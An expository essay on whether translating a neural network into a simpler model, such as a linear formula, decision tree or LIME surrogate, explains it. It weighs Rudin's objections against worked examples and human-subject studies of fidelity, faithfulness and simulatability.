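# Whether translating a neural network into a simpler network explains it

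## The objection and the reply

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the total. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes on a positive total unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and networks in everyday use have millions or billions of them. A training procedure adjusts the parameters in small steps until the network's outputs on a large collection of examples are close to the desired ones.

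A linear model is much simpler. Its output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. For example, a linear model with three parameters might value a flat at 50,000 euros, plus 4,000 for every square metre, minus 10,000 for every kilometre from the city centre.

Anyone who has a network's parameters can compute everything the network does, but this is little help in understanding it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that people understand such code well enough to teach it to students. After training, the same people can look at the network's millions of weights but cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, remark on how odd it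 is, by the standards of the natural sciences, to have exact measurements of a system and still not understand it. In those sciences, imprecise instruments often limit what researchers can know.

Researchers often respond by building a translation, a simpler model that stands in for all or part of the trained network. Some translations are surrogate models, which researchers fit to the network's inputs and outputs while ignoring everything in between. Others are replacement models, copies of the network with some internal parts exchanged for more readable ones. Researchers can also build a translation directly from the network's parameters, as in the example further down. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) include translation in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner computations of networks with the aim of "translating them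 into human-understandable algorithms".

The objection is that translating a neural network explains nothing, because the result is often another network or something much like one.

### What the objection claims

The objection runs together three claims, and an answer to one of them can leave the other two standing.

One objection is that the simpler network is as opaque as the original. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers can train a small network to imitate a large one, but for networks that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard benchmark, they could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and nobody understands a network of that size either. Even networks that read handwritten digits were hard to translate into a form people could understand. The exact figure dates from 2019 and concerns one benchmark, so it should not be given much weight, but a network can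 plainly shrink a great deal and still be far too complex for anyone to understand. Neuroscientists who model the brain with networks face the same complaint. Anthony Zador's essay in The Transmitter, *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026), says bluntly that, having failed to understand the brain, they now fail to understand their model of it as well. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) also points out that a person looking for a fault now has two models to troubleshoot.

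Another objection is that even if the simpler network is perfectly clear, people understand only that network, and the original is as hard to understand as before. Rudin, the best-known advocate of this view, argues that an explanatory model cannot match the original perfectly, because if it did, one could discard the original and use the explanation. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and a model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases. But this argument does not rule out a translation that matches the original exactly over a stated range of inputs and fails outside it. Such a translation is fully reliable within that range, even though it cannot replace the original.

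Rudin's other argument, that two models can produce nearly the same outputs from different information, is harder to answer. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. A close match between the two models' outputs could not show whether COMPAS uses race itself.

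The last claim is about what counts as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow a long tradition in the philosophy of science that treats an explanation as an answer to a "why" question. They note that compression alone does not provide such an answer, since a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand. Chirimuuta, in *Prediction vs. Understanding*, makes a related objection to networks that predict how neurons in the brain will fire. Scientists can use such a network to predict the firing, but not to learn why the neurons compute this function rather than another. Zador describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict them. It predicted positions very accurately, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to infer the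 gravitational forces, the implied law of gravity changed with the subset of data they looked at.

### The reply

Defenders of translation can grant much of this about large substitutes and deny it about small linear ones.

Rudin, who criticizes surrogate models, cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two, and therefore recommends models with few terms. Zador makes a similar point about scientific theories. Hodgkin and Huxley described the electrical impulse of a nerve cell with four variables and a handful of parameters, which is short enough for a scientist to run the theory mentally. Lillicrap and Kording also regard compactness as necessary for understanding, at least so far, and use tic-tac-toe as an example. There are 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules in order cannot be beaten. If those rules replaced a network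 that plays perfect tic-tac-toe, it would be strange to object that one mystery had replaced another.

Linearity also makes a model easier to understand. Chirimuuta attributes this to proportionality: doubling an input doubles its contribution, so a scientist can tell roughly what will happen before doing any calculation. The contributions also add up, so a person can learn the effect of each input separately. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, calls this property decomposability, since a reader can see what each input contributes from the sign and size of its weight. With ten yes-or-no inputs, a linear model needs only eleven numbers, while an arbitrary function may need a table of 1,024 entries.

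A person can also work out the output of such a model by hand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model simulatable if a person, given the input and the parameters, can step through every calculation in reasonable time. The substitute is not opaque to someone who can do this, though the original network may still be.

A simpler network has to differ from the original in some ways to be easier to understand. Chirimuuta notes that a model reproducing every feature of the brain would be no more comprehensible than the brain, and the same holds for an exact copy of a neural network. The demand to explain why a system uses a particular function can also be partly met. Chirimuuta criticizes large networks for failing to explain this, but exempts the older, nearly linear models of neurons in the visual system. The function was explicit in those models, so scientists could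 ask whether it was an efficient way to encode visual information, and therefore why the brain might use it. They can't ask this about a function that is still hidden in a network.

The clear models predicted responses to dots and bars of light fairly well but failed on natural images. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner dispute Chirimuuta's conclusion that scientists must trade prediction against understanding. They argue that how easy a model is to understand is a separate matter from how much it helps people understand its subject. They make this point to defend complicated models, but it also means that a simple model can be easy to understand and still teach very little about its subject.

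### Few parameters and linear effects

The reply combines two conditions, linearity and small size, and a model can meet one without the other. A linear model may have 50,000 weights, one for each word in a vocabulary. A reader can look up any single weight, but nobody can keep the whole model in mind or add up the weights for a long document by hand. Lipton concludes that linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a sufficiently large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A nonlinear network with a dozen parameters is easy to evaluate on paper, but the effect of one input may depend on the values of the others, so no single number describes that effect.

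How small a model must be is partly a matter of taste. Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but observes that human limits leave room for only a few orders of magnitude of disagreement. The blog post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* proposes a stricter test, in which a person studies the model for a few hours and must then operate it with pen and blank paper, without access to the parameters. This rules out copying numbers from a long list but allows procedures that are slow to carry out if they are easy to remember.

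Even in a small model, reading weights one at a time can also mislead, because a weight describes an input's effect given the other inputs in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and the risk of flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. And the weights will not help if the inputs mean nothing to the reader.

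### A network with thirteen parameters

A small case makes it possible to check both sides. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, three ReLU units and one output y:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 10)

h3 = ReLU(x2 + 1)

y = h1 + h2 − h3 − 9

Each unit has two weights and a constant (some of them zero), and the output has three weights and a constant, which makes 13 parameters.

Now let both inputs lie between 0 and 5. The total inside h1 is then never negative, the total inside h2 never falls below 5, and the total inside h3 never falls below 1. No unit ever has a negative total to turn into zero, so the ReLUs make no difference and one can strike them out:

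y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 10) − (x2 + 1) − 9 = 2x1 − x2

The constants cancel. Two weights do the work of 13 parameters, and on this range the match is exact.

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | Network | 2x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | −5 | −5 |
| 0, 20 | 20 | 0 | 21 | −10 | −20 |

The last row lies outside the range. The total inside h2 is −10, so the unit outputs zero and the formula fails. When the inputs are positive and x2 exceeds x1 by more than 10, the network computes y = x1 − 10, so x2 has no effect. Someone who trusted the formula there would be wrong about both the output and which inputs matter.

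Within the range, the formula fully accounts for the outputs. It shows that raising x1 by one adds two to the output, whatever x2 is, and that the output is zero exactly when x2 is twice x1. Neither fact is obvious from the thirteen separate numbers.

The formula 2x1 − x2 leaves out how the network computes its output. The 2 in front of x1 is the sum of contributions through h1 and h2, and the −1 in front of x2 is the sum of one positive and two negative contributions. These details matter when a researcher ablates part of the network, which means switching it off to see what changes. Ablating h2 at the input (3, 2) drops the output from 4 to −7, but nothing in the formula corresponds to h2, so the drop can't be predicted from the formula alone. The formula also doesn't show where it stops working. The derivation does, because it records the conditions under which all three units stay on,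 and a person who keeps it along with the formula understands a good deal more than a person who keeps only the formula.

The trick behind the example works for ReLU networks of any size. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) explain that such a network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off. It therefore divides the input space into regions, each with its own linear formula. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) uses this fact to derive the linear classifier that is equivalent to a classifying network at any given input. So every ReLU network has an exact linear translation, at least locally.

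The network above has only seven regions, but Sattelberg and colleagues report that in trained networks the number typically grows as the number of ReLU units raised to the power of the number of inputs. Image recognition networks often have 1,000 or more inputs, so listing all their formulas is infeasible. Any single formula for such a network would also have at least a thousand weights for each output, so it would be linear but not small. Lipton warns that a local explanation of an image classifier may also change a lot when a single pixel changes. The 13-parameter network is a favourable case because one short formula happens to cover every input of interest.

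### Fidelity, mechanistic faithfulness and simulatability

The example separates three properties that loose talk of a "good" translation tends to blur.

Fidelity is how closely the translation's outputs match the original's on a stated set of inputs. The formula 2x1 − x2 has perfect fidelity between 0 and 5 but poor fidelity at (0, 20), so a fidelity score means little without its set of inputs. Average fidelity can also mislead. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities and found that a surrogate could match a network closely while missing the network's gains in accuracy over simpler models. In several cases the surrogate did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

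A translation is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs by the same intermediate steps as the original network. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many different algorithms put a list in order and the sorted list does not show which one was used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the idea into a test that requires the intermediate values in the explanation to closely match the network's own values at each layer. A network computing ReLU(2x1) − ReLU(x2) would fail that test as a translation of the 13-parameter network. Its outputs are identical for inputs between 0 and 5, but it has two units where the original has three, and neither computes anything the original computes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) sets a standard between matching outputs and matching steps, which is whether two models' outputs change in the same way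 when a researcher removes parts of the input one at a time. Researchers can check this without access to either model's internals.

Simulatability depends only on the translation and the person using it. A simulatable translation answers the complaint that the substitute is as opaque as the network it replaces, but it can still be wrong about that network. Fidelity partly answers the complaint that people understand only the substitute, because it justifies using the substitute to predict the original's outputs within the tested range. People need mechanistic faithfulness to draw conclusions about what information the original uses or what will happen after an ablation. Olah treats a lack of faithfulness as more serious than a lack of simplicity, which is reasonable because an unfaithful translation can leave its reader confident and mistaken, while a faithful but clumsy one only takes more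 effort to understand.

Asking for a "why" can mean two things. A mechanistically faithful account can explain why the 13-parameter network outputs 4 at (3, 2), using the values 5, 11 and 3. But no property of the translation explains why the network computes 2x1 − x2 rather than, say, x1 − 2x2. If training had produced those 13 numbers, the answer would lie in the training examples and goal. Lillicrap and Kording think the best available understanding of neural networks comes from the learning rules and objectives that people wrote themselves.

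## Experiments on whether people understand small linear models

The reply assumes that people can understand a linear model with few parameters. Experiments support this assumption only in part.

### Guessing what a price formula will predict

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms, the floor area and the distance to the subway. One version of the model used only two of the eight:

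price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version used all eight. The researchers gave both versions the same constant and the same weights for bathrooms and floor area. Rounded to the nearest $100,000, the two versions predicted the same price for nearly all the apartments the researchers chose. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions, so everyone got almost the same advice and only the presentation differed.

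The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, the others guessed what the model would predict for a new apartment, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the selling price. The study's published version (2021) gives these averages:

| Model as presented | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the prediction | Error of own estimate | Own estimate for an oddly laid out apartment |
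|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight inputs, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |

Guessing the model's prediction is the closest of these tasks to simulatability, and the people who saw the two-input formula did it best by a wide margin. They still missed by an average of $132,000, for apartments whose predicted prices averaged about $1.2 million. Anyone who calculated the sum would have missed by at most $50,000, because of rounding, so many participants must have estimated. The people who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. Eight terms is still within the range that Rudin cites in favour of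 short models.

Understanding the formula better did not make people use it better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it closely would have improved their estimates. But those who saw the two-input formula followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-input model with its weights hidden. All four groups still did far better than the people without a model, whose estimates were off by $331,000. A third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, measured how far people moved their first estimate towards the model's prediction, and again found no significant difference between the two-input formula and the eight-input model with hidden weights.

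To test whether people notice when the formula makes a mistake, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however little space is left. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 participants and all prices divided by ten, had the same result.

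Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment, and that those who had just guessed the model's prediction correctly already had a high figure in mind. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, left out the guessing step and warned some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the price if they saw no warning, but made no significant difference if they did. This fits the distraction account well, although all four experiments used laypeople and the same housing model.

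### Running a model by hand

Because a price estimate can be roughly right, it is hard to tell from one whether a person has followed the calculation. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people work through models step by step, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best. Each person worked with three kinds of model: a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions; a logistic regression, which uses a fixed formula to turn a linear model's total into a probability; and a small network of ReLU units in layers of three. All the models had two to five inputs with no real-world meaning, and gave a yes or a no.

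Participants first calculated the answer for one input on a worksheet with a box for every multiplication and sum. The researchers then changed the input slightly and asked for the new answer. This time participants could see their earlier working but had no boxes to fill in. Random guessing would get each question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
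|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

These are poor scores for models that researchers routinely call interpretable. The logistic regression had at most five weights and a constant, yet more than a third of participants got the wrong answer even with a worksheet. Some participants probably made errors because they were unfamiliar with negative decimals, and Slack and colleagues think that some did not understand the task. The worksheet also made participants evaluate a formula with an exponent and check whether the result exceeded 0.5, although checking whether the total was above zero would have given the same answer.

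On the original input, logistic regression was not significantly easier for people than the network, which makes sense because both required the same kind of work, filling in boxes. When the input changed, people did no better than chance with the network but were right 62% of the time with logistic regression, where they could multiply the change by one weight and adjust the total. This supports the advantage that defenders of linear models claim, although the advantage was modest.

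The researchers also counted the operations each calculation required, including every comparison and every time the program looked up a number. In one of their trees, an input that led five levels down took 17 operations and one that led ten levels down took 32. People took longer when there were more operations, for all three kinds of model, and some needed over half an hour for a network. Accuracy clearly fell as operations increased for trees, but there was no clear trend for logistic regressions or networks, perhaps because the counts within each kind varied too little.

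People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. No tree or logistic regression took that many, so the experiment can't show whether people failed because the calculation was long or because it was a neural network. Slack and colleagues also cite six experiments by Isaac Lage and colleagues in which more complicated sets of if-then rules slowed people down without significantly reducing their accuracy.

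### When a linear model is no clearer than a network

The models in these experiments had few inputs, and in the apartment study everyone knew what the inputs meant. Lipton argues that linear models often lose both advantages in practice. Networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data. To match their accuracy, a linear model often needs inputs that specialists have already combined and transformed, and a weight on such an input means little to anyone who does not know how it was made. In work by Lipton and colleagues on medical records, linear models came close to a network's performance only when they used such inputs, so much of the complexity had moved from the model into the inputs.

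*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity (2020)* offers a partial defence of linear models. It ranks types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions, and proves that linear models and decision trees are strictly easier than neural networks, given standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find). For example, to find the smallest number of yes-or-no inputs that would have to change to reverse a linear model's decision, a computer can rank the inputs by how far each change would move the total, then change them in that order until the decision flips. No such shortcut works for neural networks in general. But the theorem is about how a computer's work grows as models get larger, so it is compatible with Lipton's point about compact networks.

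Correlated inputs cause trouble even when a model is small and its inputs are familiar. Take four flats:

| Size (m²) | Rooms | Price (thousand euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 180 |
| 50 | 2 | 210 |
| 70 | 2 | 310 |
| 80 | 3 | 340 |

The best-fitting linear model that uses only the number of rooms is

price = 100 + 80 × rooms

If size is added as an input, the best fit becomes exact:

price = 5 × size − 20 × rooms

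The weight on rooms has gone from plus 80 to minus 20. Both models are correct. Flats with more rooms cost more because they are larger, but between two flats of the same size, the one with more rooms has smaller rooms and costs less. The eight-input model in the apartment experiments also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought this weight might have confused participants or looked like an error.

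Suppose a network had learned to predict home prices, in thousands of euros, as exactly 5 × size − 20 × rooms, and a researcher fitted a surrogate model to its outputs using only the number of rooms. In the surrogate, an extra room would add 80,000 euros to the price. But if the owner divided a room in two with a new wall, the network's predicted price would fall by 20,000 euros. A linear surrogate fitted around a single input can mislead in the same way whenever it leaves out something the network uses.

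### Recent studies of prediction and understanding

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found that the number of terms in a rule is a poor predictor of whether people can work it out from examples. Each of their 1,250 participants saw political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no description of it, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. The researchers expected people to succeed only if the rule used a concept that comes readily to mind, amounted to a single idea, and applied that idea as a person would. Accuracy was 85% for rules that met all three conditions and 54% for the rest, barely above chance.

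Ranking posts by their number of first-person pronouns only requires counting, but participants could hardly predict the ranking because few of them thought of pronouns. They were good at predicting a large language model's ranking of posts by how factual they sounded. So people can sometimes predict a network with billions of parameters without translating it into a simpler one, if it does something familiar.

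This is weaker evidence against small models than it might seem. Participants whose description fully matched the real rule made 97.5% correct predictions, so the hard part was discovering the rule, which a translation gives people. The study also shows why good prediction is weak evidence of understanding. When the algorithm ranked posts by likes alone, many participants thought that retweets, replies or views mattered too. Their predictions were still right because these numbers tend to rise with likes.

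A correct explanation does not guarantee that people will understand a model either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter? (2026)* tested people on a simulated classifier that judged a curve by the peaks and troughs in one region, and varied how correct the explanations were. Moderately incorrect explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's output, but fully correct ones did not ensure that they predicted it well. Some people also struggle to read explanations. *CoAX (2026)*, a study of how people use scores for each input's importance or contribution, excluded 165 people who failed basic comprehension questions, while 335 others took part.

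### How few is few enough

People can estimate a model's output at a glance when it has two familiar inputs with round weights, but not when it has eight inputs. The apartment experiments did not test the numbers in between. *Rules or Weights? (2026)* suggests what people do as the number of inputs grows. In a preliminary study with 24 participants, some participants who had a linear model's weights focused on the inputs with the largest effects and approximated the rest, since they needed only the sign of the total. This works when a few inputs dominate but fails when many small contributions add up.

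Two weights also seem few enough to remember. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, participants made first guesses before seeing the model's predictions, and those who had seen the two-input formula guessed closer to the predictions than the others did. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the values of a bathroom and a square foot. This result partly meets the from-memory test in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*.

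Many models can be cut down to this size with little loss of accuracy. *How Simple Can It Get? (2026)* reduced equations for financial decisions in stages, down to simple tallies. Removing weak inputs lowered accuracy by almost nothing, and discarding the sizes of the effects often made little difference either. The 36 people surveyed said the simpler forms were easier, but they were not tested on decisions. Pruning is riskier in a translation, because removing a correlated input can change the meaning of the remaining weights, as it did with the four flats.

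Someone who wants to know the effect of changing one input needs only one weight, so they can use a much longer linear model, as long as the other inputs can stay fixed. An analyst looking for faults can also use a longer model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their odd apartments by reading the formula, where the $350,000 weight on bathrooms made it obvious that extra bathrooms would inflate the price.

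## Linear models and decision trees fitted to opaque models

The people in these experiments only had to understand the simple model they were shown. Researchers build a surrogate model to help people learn about a more complicated model, the original. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) therefore distinguishes fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original's, from accuracy, which is how closely a model's outputs match the correct answers. A surrogate that reproduced every output of the original, including its mistakes, would have perfect fidelity but be no more accurate.

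A global surrogate has to match the original model on all inputs of interest, while a local one has to match it only near a single input, such as one loan application, so each application needs its own surrogate. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, note that linear models are usually too rigid to copy a whole network, so researchers tend to use decision trees for global surrogates and linear models for local ones.

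### A decision tree for handwritten digits

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images, then used the network's outputs to train a tree. The experiment is dated, but it shows clearly what a global surrogate can and cannot do.

An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time, for example whether a certain pixel is dark. Frosst and Hinton's soft tree uses the whole image at every branching point. It multiplies each of the 784 pixels by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability of going right rather than left. Eight levels of branching lead to 256 leaves, each holding a fixed list of ten probabilities, one for each digit. The tree's answer comes from the leaf the image is most likely to reach.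 Averaging over all the leaves would have been slightly more accurate, but the explanation for every image would then have included every branching point in the tree.

Frosst and Hinton trained one tree on the correct labels alone and another on a mix of those labels and the network's outputs. The outputs carry more information than a label because they can show, for instance, that a particular 3 looks rather like an 8.

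| Model | Correct on test images |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.21% |
| Tree trained on the labels alone | 94.45% |
| Tree trained on the labels and the network's outputs | 96.76% |

Training the tree on the network's outputs closed about half of the gap, but the better tree still made four times as many errors as the network. Frosst and Hinton do not report the tree's fidelity, but the error rates imply that the tree and the network gave different answers on between 2.45% and 4.03% of the test images. The method did less well on a collection of printed capital letters, where training on the outputs of a group of networks that scored 95.9% raised a tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%.

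Parts of the tree are easy to read. In a smaller version with four levels, one of the last branching points separates 3s from 8s, and its weights, displayed as an image, show the two places where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. But to follow one image through the full tree's eight branchings, a person would have to use more than 6,000 weights, and the whole tree has about 200,000 parameters. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2019) leaves soft trees out of its comparisons on the grounds that they are "more like a tree-shaped neural network". Engineers still use soft trees, but the one in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), which nearly matched a neural network, had over 400 parameters and offered little or no interpretability.

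Ordinary trees are easier to follow if they are shallow. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) fitted them to a digit-recognition network with 99.25% accuracy and stopped at ten levels because people find deeper trees extremely hard to understand. At every depth tested, the trees fitted to the network performed better than trees trained on the labels. Erasmus and colleagues point out that a tree with no size limit can approximate a network arbitrarily closely, but that trees that closely approximate useful networks tend to be very large.

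Frosst and Hinton propose using their tree in place of the network when someone has to be able to explain individual decisions. They never presented it as an account of the network's inner workings, and they write that it "works in a completely different way". Some of the tree's structure comes from how it was trained and has nothing to do with the network. Training tended to get stuck with almost every image going the same way at a branching point, so they added a penalty that pushed each branching towards an even split. The first split in the tree therefore gives no grounds for concluding that the network also begins by dividing the digits into those two groups.

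The same caution applies to conclusions about the world drawn from a tree. Frosst and Hinton also trained a tree to predict the winner of Connect Four games. Its first split separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre, and they took this as a discovery about the game. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a model can predict outcomes reliably without sharing the structure of whatever produces them. On their view, the division into two kinds of Connect Four game is a hypothesis that someone would have to test against the game itself.

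### LIME

A method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) gives up on covering every input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain one output of any model, using nothing except the ability to run that model. Call the original model f, the input x, and the surrogate g. LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly g matches f near x, and the second measures how complicated g is. For linear surrogates, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over many altered copies z of the input:

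L = Σ πx(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the input are still present in the copy z. The weight πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original input grows. The width σ controls how fast the weight shrinks, and so how large the neighbourhood is. Ω rules out surrogates with more than a chosen number, K, of non-zero weights.

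In practice the procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of copies, each with a random selection of parts deleted or greyed out.
3. Run the original model on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the unaltered input.
5. Choose K parts with the lasso, a fitting method that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fit their weights by least squares.

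The result is a short list of parts, each with a number for how much it raises or lowers the output.

Such lists can reveal faults even in a model with high accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that was 94% accurate at telling whether newsgroup messages were about Christianity or atheism. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

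They also deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. The classifier called an animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

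The students had learned something true about the original model from a surrogate that ignored its internal parts. They could do this because LIME changes the input and observes the effect. If greying out the snow changes the output, the classifier does respond to that part of the picture. But the test was easy, because it had a single planted fault that anyone could see by looking at the highlighted patches. The choice of image parts also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". A list of patches could not explain this behaviour, because the colour is everywhere.

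### How the neighbourhood changes the weights

The weights also depend on how far from the input the copies may stray. The network with thirteen parameters shows why. If x1 stays at 0, the network outputs −x2 for values of x2 between 0 and 10, and −10 for anything higher. Suppose someone wants to explain its output at x2 = 8, which is −8, and fits a straight line to five evenly spaced points around it, all counted equally:

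| Values of x2 used | Weight on x2 | Surrogate's output at x2 = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | −1 | −8 |
| 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | −0.8 | −7.6 |
| 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 | −0.65 | −6.4 |

Each of the three is the best straight line for its points. The wider neighbourhoods include both the region where x2 matters and the region where it has no effect, and the line fitted to the widest is wrong by 1.6 at the input it was meant to explain. LIME's weighting makes the edge of the neighbourhood gradual, but someone still has to choose the width, σ.

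A surrogate's weight can even change sign depending on the size of the region it is fitted to. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then fitted linear surrogates (logistic regressions) around one point, using 2,000 samples from circles of different sizes. The first input had a positive weight in the largest circle and a negative one in the smaller circles. Fidelity improved as the circle shrank and then levelled off, which helps somewhat in choosing a size. But a surrogate for a tiny region describes little of the network's behaviour elsewhere, so Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend looking at a range of sizes instead of relying on one.

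Most users do not do this. A companion paper by the same researchers, *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021), notes that LIME's default width is a rule of thumb based on the number of inputs, so it ignores the shape of the model around the input being explained. The paper also reports that LIME and SHAP, a rival method that divides credit for an output among the inputs, gave conflicting explanations of one prediction by the same model. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random choice of copies also makes LIME's weights uncertain.

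This does not make the weights arbitrary. How the output responds to small changes and how it responds to large ones are different questions with different correct answers. If the weights are listed without their neighbourhood, the reader cannot tell which response they describe.

### Rudin's objection and the criminal-risk example

Rudin thinks surrogates have a more basic problem than the choice of settings. She argues that because a surrogate must be wrong for some inputs, a user who doesn't know which ones cannot trust it for any input.

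This is too strong for anyone who can run the original model, because they can run both models on the case at hand and see whether they agree. But this check cannot show whether the models agree for the same reasons, and on that point Rudin's example of COMPAS, the criminal-risk tool, is much harder to answer. Race had a weight in ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS even with age and criminal history included, and Rudin thinks this may have happened because COMPAS is not linear.

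An invented example shows how that can come about. Suppose a risk score depends only on age and halves with every ten years: 8 at age 20, 4 at 30 and 2 at 40. In the available records, everyone in group A is 20 and everyone in group B is 30 or 40. This linear surrogate then matches every record exactly:

score = 10 − 0.2 × age + 2 (for group A only)

The original ignores group membership. The surrogate needs it because a straight line through the scores at ages 30 and 40 gives only 6 at age 20, where the original gives 8, and the extra 2 points for group A make up the difference. The surrogate's perfect fidelity on the records is therefore not evidence that the original uses group membership.

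Running the original on people who are not in the records would reveal the mistake. For a 30-year-old in group A, the surrogate gives 6 and the original gives 4. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a surrogate that has to answer a chosen set of questions about a system, and warns that incompatible explanations will do equally well if the questions do not distinguish between them. LIME runs the model on altered inputs as well as recorded ones, which is why it could find the snow. COMPAS is proprietary, so outside researchers could not freely test it on invented defendants.

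Rudin recommends using an interpretable model instead of explaining an opaque one. From the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, the program CORELS produced a model that predicts arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but the two models have similar accuracy and similar rates of false positives and false negatives. When three rules do as well as an opaque model, there is little reason to keep the opaque model and explain it. This argument is weaker where the simple model is clearly worse, as with the trees for digits and letters, although Rudin expects that researchers can build interpretable models for images too.

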